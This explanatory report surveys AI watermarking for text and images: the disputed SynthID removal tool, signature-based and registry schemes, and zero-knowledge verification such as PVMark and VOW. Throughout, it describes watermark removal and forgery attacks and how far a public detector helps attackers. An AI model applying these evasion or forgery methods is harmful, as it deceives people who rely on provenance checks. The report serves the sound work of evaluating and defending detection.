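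OpenAI tells API users not to use repeated queries to reverse-engineer, remove or evade a watermark. This doesn't rule out repeated queries for an honest test, but an automated system may not be able to distinguish the two. A tester should therefore tell the vendor the plan and the expected number of near-identical files in advance, even though this reveals that a test is under way. Including items whose origin the vendor doesn't know gives the result some protection.

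### The claim that SynthID had been reverse-engineered

A dispute in April 2026 shows how little outsiders could settle with the detector then available. A software developer who uses the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID for images, with a method that could both remove the watermark from AI images and insert it into others. In The Verge's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (2026), Jess Weatherbed reported the claim and Google's denial, and answered the headline's question with "Kind of, but not really."

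Google's spokesperson Myriam Khan told The Verge, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." The website AIChief, which retold the story, also quotes the tool's developer as saying that SynthID is meant to make misuse costly, not to be unbreakable. Neither statement includes a success rate, so the two positions may not conflict. If the tool worked on half of all images, the developer could say that it removes watermarks and Google could still deny that it does so "systematically".

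The developer had published code, so outsiders could inspect it, run it, and see how much it damaged a picture. But AI Productivity, another website that covered the dispute, noted that neither side had produced a rigorous demonstration tested by a third party. It also said the tool might have missed the actual signal and only appeared to defeat the watermark.

Testing the removal claim requires a reliable detector. In April, Google's dedicated website was open only to selected testers, and most people had to ask Gemini, which had given contradictory answers about the White House image three months earlier. If the fault that Schenk later found already existed in April, a tester who uploaded an original image and then the altered copy in the same chat would have received the first result twice, and might have concluded that the removal tool did not work.

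With the website now open, an outsider could run a small test within the daily limit, preferably with Google's consent:

1. Generate 100 images with Google's tools and confirm that the detector flags them.
2. Check copies altered with the developer's tool, and a second set of copies that ordinary compression has damaged to a similar extent. If the detector misses far more of the first set, the tool does something that ordinary damage does not.
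3. For the forgery claim, take 100 new photographs with a camera that adds no AI processing, confirm that the detector clears them, and check them again after treatment.

If the detector cleared the untreated photographs but flagged many of the treated ones, the forgery test would clearly show that the tool can make real pictures look AI-made, whatever Google says about its internal workings. If the detector flagged none of the 100, the success rate on such photographs would probably be below 3%, but the method might still work on other kinds of picture or if someone improved it.

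Neither result would settle whether the developer had understood the watermark. The removal tool could succeed by disturbing the image enough to confuse the public detector, while Google might have a more sensitive version that still finds the mark. The test also couldn't show who was right in April, because Google has changed its detector since then and outsiders have no copy of the earlier one.

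## Watermarks that anyone can check with a public key

Anyone who uses a vendor's detection service has to hand over the content and trust the answer. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, describe two situations where this is a problem. Someone may want to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records without showing the summary to an AI company. A court may have to decide whether a vendor's model generated an offensive text, and the vendor has an interest in the outcome. In both cases, people could run the check themselves if the watermark worked like a digital signature.

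### Separate keys for making and checking a mark

The secret-key dilemma arises because an ordinary watermark uses the same key to create a mark and to find it.

A digital signature scheme has two keys and two operations:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = true or false

As with Content Credentials, the published key is enough to check a signature but not to create one. Copied text has no metadata to hold the signature, so the vendor has to embed it in the wording.

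### Hiding a signature in the wording

Fairoze and colleagues proposed the first publicly detectable scheme for text, according to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024). It works as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening stretch in the usual way. In the experiments, a stretch was 16 or 32 characters long.
2. The vendor's system hashes the opening and signs the hash with the private key. The signature is a string of 328 bits.
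3. The system combines these bits with a second hash of the opening, which makes them look random.
4. The model drafts the next stretch, and a third hash function turns the draft into a single bit. If this matches the next bit of the signature, the system keeps the draft. Otherwise, the model drafts the stretch again.
5. The system repeats step 4 until the text contains the whole signature. In a long text, it can then start again with a new opening.

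If s₁, s₂ and so on are the stretches after the opening, and cᵢ is the i-th bit to embed, the rule is

hash(s₁, s₂, …, sᵢ) = cᵢ

Suppose the next bit is 1 and the model drafts " and the council", which hashes to 0. The system rejects this draft. The model then drafts " while the panel", which hashes to 1, so the system keeps it. Each draft has about a 50% chance of matching, so each stretch of text takes about two attempts on average.

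To check a text, an outsider hashes the opening, recalculates the bit for each later stretch, reverses step 3, and tests the signature with the public key. The outsider doesn't need the model or any contact with the vendor. If the outsider doesn't know where the signed passage starts, the checking program tries every possible position.

In some passages, the model has only one likely next word. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex". If "Rex" hashes to the wrong bit, the system could keep rejecting the same draft forever. Fairoze and colleagues therefore add an error-correcting code, which lengthens the string from 328 to 360 bits and lets the checker recover the signature even if two embedding steps went wrong. The system can then accept the closest draft after a set number of failed attempts. In their tests,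 this shortened generation times for prompts that had often got stuck. However, a text with long quotations or lists of names could still produce more than two errors.

### What the proof guarantees

Fairoze and colleagues prove four properties, on the assumption that the model has enough choice in each stretch:

- The detector recognises any unaltered text that is long enough to hold the opening and the signature.
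- Nobody without the private key can create a new text that passes.
- The mark survives if an unbroken passage twice as long as a signed block remains.
- Without the public key, no efficient test can distinguish marked text from the model's ordinary output.

The chance of failure in each case is too small to matter in practice. A human text that passed by accident would amount to a forged signature, so an outsider doesn't need thousands of human texts to measure a false-positive rate.

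The guarantee against forgery covers only texts that share no passage as long as the opening with any genuine marked text. With 16-character stretches, three shared words can be enough to fall outside it, though Fairoze and colleagues note that a vendor can adapt the scheme to require a longer overlap. The signature covers the opening, and the later stretches only carry its bits. A successful check therefore proves that the vendor signed the opening, but somebody else may have written the rest.

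### Why a single edit can break the check

If an editor changes one letter of the opening, its hash becomes a completely different value and the signature no longer fits.

Changing a later stretch does similar damage because each hash also covers all the stretches before it. If the text carries 360 bits, one per stretch, and someone replaces a word in the 100th stretch, the 261 bits from that point on become effectively random. About 130 of them will be wrong, and the error correction can fix only two. Adding or deleting a letter also shifts the boundaries of every later stretch. Only an edit near the very end has a good chance of leaving the signature readable.

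In the experiments, a signed block took up about 1,000 tokens with 16-character stretches and about 2,000 with 32-character ones. If an editor changes one token in 1,000 at random, a 1,000-token block has a 37% chance of staying intact (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the editor changes one in 100, the chance falls to about 0.004%. OpenAI's keyed watermark, by comparison, usually survived changes to one word in ten. A long report can contain several signed blocks, and the checker needs only one intact block, but ordinary copy-editing would probably break them all.

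### Why short answers cannot carry a signature

A 200-token answer has roughly 900 characters, or 56 stretches of 16 characters. At one bit per stretch, the answer can hold 56 bits, about a sixth of the signature.

If the vendor tried to put six bits into each stretch, a draft would have to match all six at once, which takes 2⁶ = 64 attempts on average. The model would also need far more than 64 sensible ways to write every 16 characters, which few texts allow.

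Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) expect no drastic reduction in signature length in the foreseeable future. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, they list the minimum sizes at the usual security level: 3,072 bits for RSA, 512 for ECDSA and 384 for BLS, the type that the text scheme uses. At one bit per 16 characters, an RSA signature would need about 49,000 characters of text, or more than 10,000 tokens.

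### Speed and text quality

Checking is fast. When the starting point was known, it took about a hundredth of a second.

The evidence on text quality is conflicting. Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate 250 news-style texts per method from 0 to 100. Every method averaged between 27 and 40, including generation without a watermark, and individual scores varied widely. They take these results as support for their proof that the watermark doesn't distort the text.

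Luan and colleagues got much worse results when they tested the scheme on small Qwen2.5 models:

| Measure | No watermark | Signature in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely another model finds the text; lower is better) | 5.1 | 1,885 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 81% | 1.4% |
| Programming problems solved | 55% | 0% |
| Time per token | 25 ms | 181 ms |

The detector recognised 97.4% of unaltered 1,000-token texts. After synonym replacement or paraphrasing, detection failed.

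The two studies used different models and prompts. The original software also prevents the model from ending its answer before the signature is complete, which may have spoiled answers to problems that need only a few lines. The proof assumes that every stretch of text offers enough choice, which is often untrue of mathematics and code, so the results don't contradict it. But a vendor that claimed such a scheme leaves quality unchanged would have good evidence only for long, open-ended prose.

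### Public detection and public verifiability

Because a signature breaks easily, later designs try to avoid recovering every bit. To help judge such designs, *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public detection from public verifiability. Public detection means that anyone can run the detector using published information. This proves little about a text's origin if the same information helps people produce texts that pass. Public verifiability also requires that the vendor keep control over creating valid evidence. A vendor that published an ordinary watermark key would provide only public detection.

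Their own design, DHMark, was released in August 2026 and keeps the signature outside the text. The vendor chooses a 32-bit code, signs it and publishes it in a registry. The text contains only statistical evidence of the code:

1. A public formula expands the 32 bits into 96 check bits, each of which combines three bits of the code.
2. During generation, every candidate token gets a label that consists of the number of a check bit and a value, 0 or 1. The system prefers tokens whose value is correct.
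3. A checker treats the labels in the finished text as votes and takes the majority for each check bit. The score is the share of check bits that agree with a signed code in the registry. Text without the watermark should score about one half.

An edit corrupts some of the votes but leaves the others usable. Fu and colleagues tested this on 2,000-token texts from 30 prompts. The detector accepted all the unaltered texts and at least 29 of the 30 after each of eight alterations, such as replacing 10% of the tokens. With 500-token texts, it accepted only 24 of 30 after random deletions. They did not test paraphrasing or measure text quality.

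These results provide little evidence about whether DHMark prevents forgery. The design calls for labels that only the vendor can compute but anyone can check. The prototype uses a placeholder for this part, so the central public-key component doesn't exist yet. The registry stops people from inventing new codes, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if the labels were fully public, an attacker could write text to match a genuine code already in the registry.

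The default threshold is another weakness. The proof limits the chance of a false match to

number of codes × exp(−2n(θ − ½)²)

where n is the number of check bits counted and θ is the threshold. (This assumes that unmarked text agrees exactly half the time.) The default threshold is 0.5, which makes the exponential term equal to 1, so the formula gives no protection at all. At a threshold of 0.7 with all 96 check bits, the limit is about 1 in 2,200 for a single code but 46% for a registry of 1,000 codes.

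The experiments are also hard to reconcile with the description. Unmarked text should score about 0.5, so it should pass a threshold of 0.3 almost every time. But the prototype rejected all 90 negative examples at that threshold, so it probably applied a rule the paper does not describe.

A checker needs the "public context" of a text, which includes the prompt and the model settings. A teacher checking an essay of unknown origin wouldn't have either.

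### Detectors released as neural networks

A vendor can also train one neural network to mark text and another to detect the mark, and release only the detector. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a system, called UPV. Its protection against forgery relies on the expectation that reconstructing the marking network from the detector is much harder than the reverse, which lacks the mathematical backing of a signature.

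UPV works on much shorter texts than a signature does. In tests by Luan and colleagues, the detector checked 500 tokens in under 8 milliseconds, and the model solved 79% of mathematics problems with the watermark and 81% without it. With enough text, the detector still recognised over 85% of passages after synonym replacement, but it failed after thorough paraphrasing. It wrongly flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts (0.17%), though as with style-based detectors, the rate could differ on other kinds of text.

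Outsiders who run the same released network on the same text should get the same answer, and nobody has to upload anything. But as Luan and colleagues point out, no cryptographic link connects the network to the system that marks the text. A vendor could release a detector that misses the output of one of its products, and an outsider would have to generate text with that product to find out.

### "Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?"

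In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (October 2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland asked how much an attacker would gain from a public detector. They concluded that detection could be public as long as the vendor keeps half of the watermark secret.

The first experiment measured the risk of publishing everything. It used 1,000 answers averaging 360 tokens for the removal attacks and 1,000 human-written answers for the forgeries, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against a two-key watermark equivalent to Meta's TextSeal.

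| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answer | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Removal by changing 10% of the words | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of the words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

A detector that answers only yes or no helped attackers a little in removing the watermark and hardly at all in forging it, while detailed scores helped them a great deal. A p-value for the whole text reveals almost as much, because an attacker can work out the token scores from it.

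Milis and colleagues therefore propose that the vendor publish one of TextSeal's two keys. TextSeal chooses between the keys at random for each token, so an untouched text should contain about equal evidence for both. An attacker who uses the public key tends to upset this balance. The vendor runs a full check with both keys, then tests for imbalance.

This catches many attacks, but careful attackers can limit the imbalance. When these attackers could see token scores, their most successful forgeries made by changing words passed the public test 99.9% of the time and both of the vendor's tests 44.7% of the time. Attackers who rephrased text with the same access evaded the vendor's tests in up to 98.7% of cases, compared with 80.7% for those who rephrased without a detector. When the public detector gave only yes-or-no answers, careful attackers did about as well as those with no detector.

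Milis and colleagues focus mainly on the vendor's risk, and their evidence suggests that this risk is limited. The split key lets outsiders detect the watermark but not verify that it is genuine. Someone who has only the public key can't run the test for imbalance and would accept nearly all of those forgeries. Publishing the key also gives attackers the token scores. If the vendor offers only yes-or-no answers instead, it has to run a service, and outsiders must again trust its replies.

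The public test is also weaker than the full one. After random changes to 20% of the words, it missed 62.5% of marked texts, while the full test missed 26.9%. Sander and colleagues describe a later version, TextSeal2, that could give each verifier a separate key. Adding keys does not weaken the full test, but it makes each key less informative on its own. With four keys, the statistical link between one key and the chosen words is half as strong as with a single key.

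The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who can check | Who can make a text that passes | Length | Edits survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature in the text | Anyone | The vendor; the proof leaves out texts that reuse a genuine opening | About 1,000 tokens or more | Almost none within the signed block |
| DHMark prototype | Anyone with the registry and the context | The vendor; possibly others, for codes already in the registry | Best at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens | 10% of tokens replaced or deleted; paraphrasing untested |
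| Released neural detector (UPV) | Anyone with the network | The vendor; forgery should be hard, but there is no proof | Under 200 tokens | Many synonym changes, but not paraphrasing |
| Split key | Anyone, with the weaker test | The vendor; others can fool the public test | Tested at about 360 tokens | Some word changes, but usually not rephrasing |

### The same problem in images

An image has more room for a signature than a short text, but the signature has to survive compression and cropping. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, designed a scheme that computes a compact description of the image, signs it, and hides the description and signature in the image as a watermark. A checker tests the signature and compares the signed description with the image. Mild compression should change the description very little.

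They prove that the scheme works if its components are secure, but the component that describes the picture is not. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that its description matches that of a different picture. Normally, a leading copy-detection model had a 98.6% chance of rating a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching one. After changes of at most 4 steps on the 255-step colour scale, this fell to 5.7%. A forger could therefore attach a genuine signature to the wrong picture. They also found that a publicly available watermark could hold at most about 200 bits, too few for even the signature, but they expect this limit to be easier to overcome than the insecure descriptions.

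### Why vendors keep their keys secret

No large vendor appears to have deployed a public-key watermark for text. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI keep the keys to their text watermarks private. Meta has released TextSeal's code, but that doesn't give outsiders the key to any live product.

The reason given is the risk of removal and forgery. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote in 2025 that releasing a detector would weaken security, and *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) warns that forged text could harm the vendor it appears to come from. Milis and colleagues' forgery results show that this concern is justified for ordinary watermarks.

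This objection is weaker against signatures, which are designed to prevent forgery. Their main problems are that they need long text and break when it is edited. Many chat answers are far shorter than 1,000 tokens, and people often edit the longer ones. Fairoze and colleagues recommend their scheme only for long texts where resistance to editing doesn't matter. A company that publishes long official statements unchanged could use it today, but most answers from a general chatbot would lack a usable signature. PVMark and VOW therefore keep the key secret and have the vendor prove that it used the key correctly.

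A public key also does not ensure that a vendor marks all its output. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* points out that a vendor could publish its detection method and still sell unmarked text to selected customers as a ghostwriting service.

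## Proving that a secret detector was run honestly

A vendor can keep its watermark key secret and still prove that it calculated a detection result correctly. A signed result, which users can request under the EU Code of Practice, shows only which answer the service gave. PVMark and VOW, two designs for text, let outsiders check whether the service calculated that answer correctly. Both require the vendor to commit to a key in advance.

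### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a published value that ties somebody to a secret without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash. If a vendor publishes the hash of a long random key, nobody can work out the key from it, but the vendor can't later switch keys because the new key's hash wouldn't match.

Unless the vendor has committed to a key in advance, even a correctly calculated result means little. The vendor could deny having generated a text by running the detector with the wrong key, or claim somebody else's text by trying many keys until one matched by chance. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a vendor that tries 100,000 random keys has a 63% chance of finding at least one that flags a given human text.

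A zero-knowledge proof lets one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a statement about a secret is true, without revealing anything else about the secret. For a green–red watermark, the statement could be:

> I know a key that matches the published commitment, and under this key the text contains 80 green tokens.

An honest prover can produce a proof that passes. If the statement is false, a proof has a negligible chance of passing. The verifier learns how many tokens are green, because the statement includes that number, but does not learn the key or which tokens are green.

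To make such a proof, the prover first translates the calculation into equations called constraints. For example, the constraint b(1 − b) = 0 makes b a yes-or-no value, because it is true only if b is 0 or 1. The proof then shows that the prover knows secret values that satisfy all the constraints. Additions and multiplications take little computation to prove this way, but sorting a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes a lot.

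### What a vendor proves with PVMark

Duan and colleagues designed PVMark as an addition to existing watermarks. The vendor first publishes a hash of its key. If someone later disputes the origin of a text, the vendor runs the detector and produces a proof. For the green–red scheme, the proof covers three steps:

1. **Random numbers.** A hash function turns the key, the previous token and the current token into a random-looking number.
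2. **Comparison.** If the number is below a fixed threshold, the token is green and gets a 1. Otherwise, it gets a 0.
3. **Summation.** The ones must add up to the number of green tokens that the vendor reports.

The comparison takes extra work because the proof uses arithmetic that wraps around at a very large prime number, as hours do on a clock, so "smaller than" has no direct meaning. The vendor instead proves that the difference between the two numbers falls within a certain range.

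The researchers also applied PVMark to Segment-Watermark, which hides a message in the text, such as the identity of the model's owner. This scheme needs a further step, called mapping, in which a secret table assigns each token to a position in the message. The vendor hashes every entry in the table, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and publishes that final hash in advance. The proof then shows that each assignment comes from the table that produced the published hash.

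For SynthID-Text, the vendor proves 30 values of 0 or 1 for each token instead of one, which makes the proof much slower.

The verifier receives the text, the settings, the total and the proof. After checking the proof, the verifier calculates the watermark score from the total and compares the score with the threshold. These steps don't require the key or the language model.

The proof also has to show that the vendor used the committed key. Duan and colleagues say that the commitment stops a vendor from denying a text by switching keys, but their step-by-step construction for the green–red scheme does not list the commitment among the proof's public inputs. Reviewers of a real implementation should check that the proof ties the key to the commitment.

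### Changes to the watermark, and the cost of a proof

A vendor can't add PVMark to text it has already marked. The original green–red scheme shuffles the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes too much computation to prove, so PVMark replaces this step with a hash and a fixed threshold. The researchers also had to choose unusual hash functions designed for such proofs. SHA-256, a common hash function, failed their test because its outputs were not spread evenly over the range of numbers the proof system uses. The vendor has to use the new functions when it generates the text, or the adapted detector will find nothing. According to the researchers, these changes had almost no effect on detection, text quality or resistance to edits.

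The table shows the lowest total times for preparing and producing a proof on their server.

| Watermark | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Green–red | 200 | About 16 seconds |
| Green–red | 2,000 | About 30 seconds |
| SynthID-Text | 200 | About 32 seconds |
| SynthID-Text | 2,000 | About 175 seconds |
| Segment-Watermark | 1,920 | About 75 seconds, with the six message positions processed in parallel |

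These times rely on folding, a technique that combines the checks on successive batches of tokens into one. Folding normally makes the running total public after each batch, which would reveal how many green tokens each batch contains. PVMark therefore publishes only a hash of each running total combined with another secret value.

Checking a proof took less than two seconds. For 200 tokens with the green–red scheme, the proofs were between 0.8 and 14 kilobytes, depending on the proof system. A vendor could easily spend three minutes on a proof for a court case, but could hardly do so for every request to a public detection service.

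With PVMark, both the vendor and the verifier see the text. This lack of privacy matters little for a text already part of a lawsuit, but a hospital could not use PVMark to check confidential patient letters without showing them to the vendor.

### A proof for code watermarks

*Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to computer programs. Its system, RoSeMary, marks code by renaming variables and making other changes that don't affect what the program does, such as replacing one type of loop with another. A neural network reads a four-bit signature from each function, and the owner proves that this signature is close enough to its secret one. The 17-kilobyte proof took about seven seconds to produce and about 0.12 seconds to check.

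The detector behind this proof is weak. It wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of unmarked code, about the rate expected from a four-bit signature, which matches by chance one time in 16. Longer signatures would reduce this rate, and in tests with up to 16 bits they did not make the proof slower to check.

The proof also fixes the neural network in advance, but not the owner's signature. Zhang and colleagues' version of the statement would let an owner run the network on anybody's code and enter the result as its own signature. To rule this out, the owner would need to commit to the signature beforehand.

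Their proof system also starts from secret random values that somebody has to destroy afterwards, because anyone who kept them could fake proofs. The researchers reuse values from a public ceremony. An outsider should be suspicious if a vendor generated these values alone.

### How VOW checks a text without revealing it

Luan and colleagues released VOW in April 2026 for organisations that want to check text they already hold, such as internal reports or proprietary code. The organisation, called the auditor, does most of the detection itself and asks the vendor's service only for the part that needs the key. In VOW's version of the green–red scheme, whether a token is green depends on the key, the token itself and the two tokens before it.

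1. **Setup record.** Before using the watermark, the vendor signs and publishes a record that contains a public key matching the secret watermark key. The record also fixes how to split the text into tokens, the expected share of green tokens, the statistical test and its threshold. Finally, it states which system and which outputs the vendor promises to mark.
2. **Blinding.** The auditor lists every combination of a token and its context, counting repeated combinations once. The auditor disguises each one with a fresh random number and sends the disguised values to the service.
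3. **Evaluation and batch proof.** The service applies the secret key to each value and returns the results. A single 64-byte proof shows that it used the key from the setup record for all of them.
4. **Count and test.** The auditor checks the proof, removes the disguise and works out which tokens are green. The auditor then counts them and runs the test.

The blinding relies on the fact that the order of two exponents doesn't matter. If H(x) is a hash of the combination x, r is the auditor's random number and s is the secret key, then

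(H(x)ʳ)ˢ = (H(x)ˢ)ʳ

The auditor sends H(x)ʳ, receives (H(x)ʳ)ˢ, and removes r to get H(x)ˢ. Another hash turns this into a number between 0 and 1, and the token is green if the number is below the green share.

As a toy example, suppose we use arithmetic modulo 23, with H(x) = 3, r = 4 and s = 7. The auditor sends 3⁴, which is 12. The service returns 12⁷, which is 16. The auditor reverses the exponent 4 and gets 2, which equals 3⁷. The service sees only 12, which could have come from almost any starting number with a suitable r. If the public key is 2⁷, or 13, the proof shows that the same secret exponent leads from 2 to 13 and from 12 to 16. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the exponent.

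VOW needs a much simpler proof than PVMark because the auditor does the comparing and counting. If the auditor finds g green tokens among n distinct combinations, and the expected green share is γ, the p-value is

p = P(X ≥ g), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability γ

With n = 200 and γ = 0.5, a text should contain 100 green tokens by chance. At a threshold of one in 100,000, the auditor needs to find at least 131 to call the text watermarked.

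The service learns how many combinations the auditor sent, and may also see the account and the time of the request. It can refuse to answer, but it can't base that refusal on the text's content because it can't read the text. With PVMark, the vendor sees the text and could refuse to produce a proof that would embarrass it.

If the service returns a wrong value, the batch proof fails and the auditor rejects everything, without learning which value was wrong. A dishonest service can therefore block a check but cannot change its outcome.

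Afterwards, the auditor can give the text and a saved record of the exchange to a court or another reviewer, who can repeat the calculation using the public setup record. They should get the same result even if the vendor no longer cooperates.

### VOW's error rates and overhead

The six false alarms in a million texts mentioned earlier are consistent with VOW's nominal false-positive rate of 10 per million, which falls within the 95% confidence interval of 2 to 14 per million. At nominal rates of 1% and 0.1%, the measured rates were 0.81% and 0.07%.

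With the strictest threshold, VOW detected 93.6% of 100-token watermarked texts and 99.4% of 200-token ones. With the watermark, the small model in the test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 78% of school mathematics problems instead of 81%, and its success rate on programming problems fell from 55% to 50%. With a weaker version of the watermark, the programming success rate fell by only about one percentage point, and VOW still detected 98.7% of 200-token texts.

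Checking a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds, excluding network time. The auditor and the service exchanged about 13.5 times as much data as the text contains, or around 30 kilobytes for 500 tokens. Both figures are small enough that routine checks would be practical. Text generation also slowed, from 25 milliseconds per token to between 31 and 44, depending on the method used to select tokens.

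The proof does not make the watermark more durable. VOW detected fewer than 10% of texts that another model had paraphrased, even with the threshold relaxed to 1%. It still detected more than 85% of sufficiently long texts when the researchers replaced 30% of eligible words with synonyms.

VOW's 99.4% detection rate, achieved at a threshold 1,000 times stricter, does not establish that it works better than OpenAI's watermark, for which Rijo reports about 80% on passages of the same length. VOW makes green words more likely, which measurably lowers quality, whereas OpenAI's textGrain is designed to keep the average word probabilities unchanged. Luan and colleagues had a small open model continue news articles, while OpenAI tested its own models on psychology. Any of these differences could greatly affect the detection rate. According to Fan, OpenAI also warns that strong results under ideal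 conditions do not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use. The same caution applies to VOW, which nobody appears to have tested on a commercial chatbot.

### PVMark and VOW compared

| | PVMark | VOW |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of the text | The vendor and the verifier see it | The vendor does not see it; a later reviewer does |
| Checkable result | The vendor proves the total, and the verifier calculates the score | The vendor proves its keyed answers, and the auditor does the rest |
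| Evidence usable by others | Yes, with the text, the proof and the commitment | Yes, with the text, the saved exchange and the setup record |
| Cost | About 30 seconds (green–red) or 175 seconds (SynthID-Text) for 2,000 tokens; under 2 seconds to verify | 62 milliseconds for 500 tokens, plus network time; 13.5 times the text's size in data |
| Watermarks | Adapted green–red, SynthID-Text and Segment-Watermark | Its own version of green–red |

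VOW is the better choice for confidential documents and frequent checks. PVMark's main advantage is that it covers SynthID-Text, the method behind Google's and Anthropic's text watermarks. To use PVMark, however, either company would have to change how it generates the mark.

### What an honest result leaves open

A vendor can prove that it ran a detector correctly even if the detector is inaccurate. Luan and colleagues also tested SelfHash, an older green–red variant, at a nominal rate of one false alarm in 100,000. It produced 136 false alarms in a million texts, almost 14 times the expected number. A vendor could prove that it had computed every one of those results correctly, so outsiders still have to measure the error rates on texts of known origin. VOW makes this easier by giving the auditor an exact p-value for each text.

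The proof also cannot show that the vendor uses the key only in the system named in the setup record. If the vendor used the same key in an undeclared product, or a former employee took a copy, text from other systems would pass the test too. Somebody would have to audit how the vendor stores and uses its keys to rule this out.

VOW also gives auditors the detailed feedback that makes forgery possible without the key. In the main experiment, all 1,000 forged texts passed. The blinding prevents the service from recognising suspicious text in the requests. The service can still limit the number of requests, which would hinder forgers more than honest auditors, who need only one request per text. PVMark also reveals exact totals, but the vendor sees each text and can refuse a long series of similar ones.

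An auditor could also mislead by submitting a short excerpt in the hope of a negative result, or by testing a text against several setup records and reporting only the one that gave a positive. Luan and colleagues recommend fixing both the text and the record before the check. A reviewer should ask for evidence that the auditor did so.

### Checking by random sampling whether the vendor marks its output

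The largest gap in the proof is that it doesn't establish whether the vendor marks its product's output. A vendor that never does so can still prove that it ran the detector honestly.

The setup record fixes the vendor's promise in advance. Desyatirikov found that Anthropic's public list of watermarked models changed between September and November 2026. If the vendor signed and dated each version of such a list, an outsider could prove which promise applied when a model wrote a particular text, and the vendor could not respond to a failed test by saying that the product had never been included.

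The outsider can then test the promise:

1. List the products, models and kinds of output that the setup record covers.
2. Choose random combinations of these, and generate answers through ordinary accounts.
3. Keep the answers unchanged, and record the date and the version of the setup record.
4. Run the VOW check on every answer and save the evidence.
5. Compare the share of detected answers with the detector's known detection rate for similar text.

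Even a good detector misses some marked text, so a few misses don't prove that the vendor left answers unmarked. Suppose the vendor promises to mark every chatbot answer of at least 200 tokens, and the detector finds 99.4% of marked answers. If the vendor marked them all, the detector should miss about three in a random sample of 500 such answers, and the chance of nine or more misses would be less than 1%. Nine or more misses would therefore be strong evidence that some answers weren't marked. If 2% of the answers were unmarked, the chance of nine or more misses would be about 90%.

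A weak watermark makes it much harder to tell whether some answers were left unmarked. A detector that catches 80% of marked answers would miss about 100 out of 500 even if all of them were marked. If 2% were unmarked, there would be only about eight more misses, which could easily be chance. Longer answers would help, because the detector misses fewer of them.

The tester also needs a reliable figure for the detection rate. If that figure was measured on essays but the sample is code, many misses may only reflect that code leaves little choice of wording. The sample from each product should be large enough to analyse separately, because an unmarked product that supplies only 1% of the answers would barely change the overall result.

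Testers can sample only the output they can obtain, so they would miss unmarked text that the vendor sold privately to selected customers. The setup record could also cover so little that the vendor can easily keep its promise. For example, a record that named only one small product would not support an advertisement that all of the company's output is detectable, even if every sampled answer passed.

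## Why vendors overstate reliability, and who can make them prove it

PVMark and VOW only help if a vendor agrees to use them. Otherwise, outsiders mostly depend on the figures vendors choose to publish. How far to trust those figures depends on what a vendor gains from a high or low number, and whether anyone can demand the evidence behind it.

### Companies that sell detectors

A high accuracy figure helps a company sell its style-based detector. Few customers can check the figure, because a large enough test is expensive.

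A student whom a detector wrongly accuses will complain, perhaps publicly, but when a detector misses an AI-written essay, usually nobody finds out. A seller therefore risks less by overstating how much AI text its detector catches than by understating how often it flags human text. The independent tests of Pangram fit this pattern, since they supported its claims about false positives much better than its claims about missed text.

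Vendors don't always give in to the incentive to exaggerate. Researchers can buy access to Pangram's detector, so the company has to expect outside tests, and it has published benchmark results showing that its new version did worse than the old one. A seller with a weak product has nothing to gain from an outside test, so it is probably the most tempted to exaggerate.

### Companies that mark their own output

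An AI company that marks its output complies with EU law and earns some goodwill. It may also lose users who don't want others to recognise their text as AI-written, especially if the mark works well.

OpenAI faced this choice before any law required a text watermark. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal cited inside sources and documents in reporting that OpenAI had discussed such a watermark for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the Journal's sources described the method as 99.9% effective on long enough texts. An internal survey found that a text detector would put off nearly a third of ChatGPT users, while a global survey OpenAI commissioned found four-to-one support for AI detection and transparency.

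OpenAI gave other reasons for holding the watermark back. It said detection could particularly affect non-native English speakers, who may use ChatGPT to improve their writing. In a blog post it revised after the Journal's report, it also called evasion "trivial" and said the watermark withstood small changes but worked poorly against translation, rewriting by another model, and inserting and then deleting special characters.

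The two descriptions don't conflict, because a watermark can be 99.9% effective on long, unedited text and still be trivial to evade. But The Decoder gives neither a text length nor a false-positive rate for the 99.9% figure, so it can't be compared with the 80% to 95% that OpenAI reported for textGrain in 2026.

The 2024 accounts show that OpenAI knew a watermark might drive users away, but not that this determined its decision. Without an industry standard, users could have switched to a rival's unmarked model, so the watermark could have hurt OpenAI without making AI text in general much easier to recognise. OpenAI also saw a risk in doing nothing, since the documents warned that its "credibility as responsible actors" depended on having a plan.

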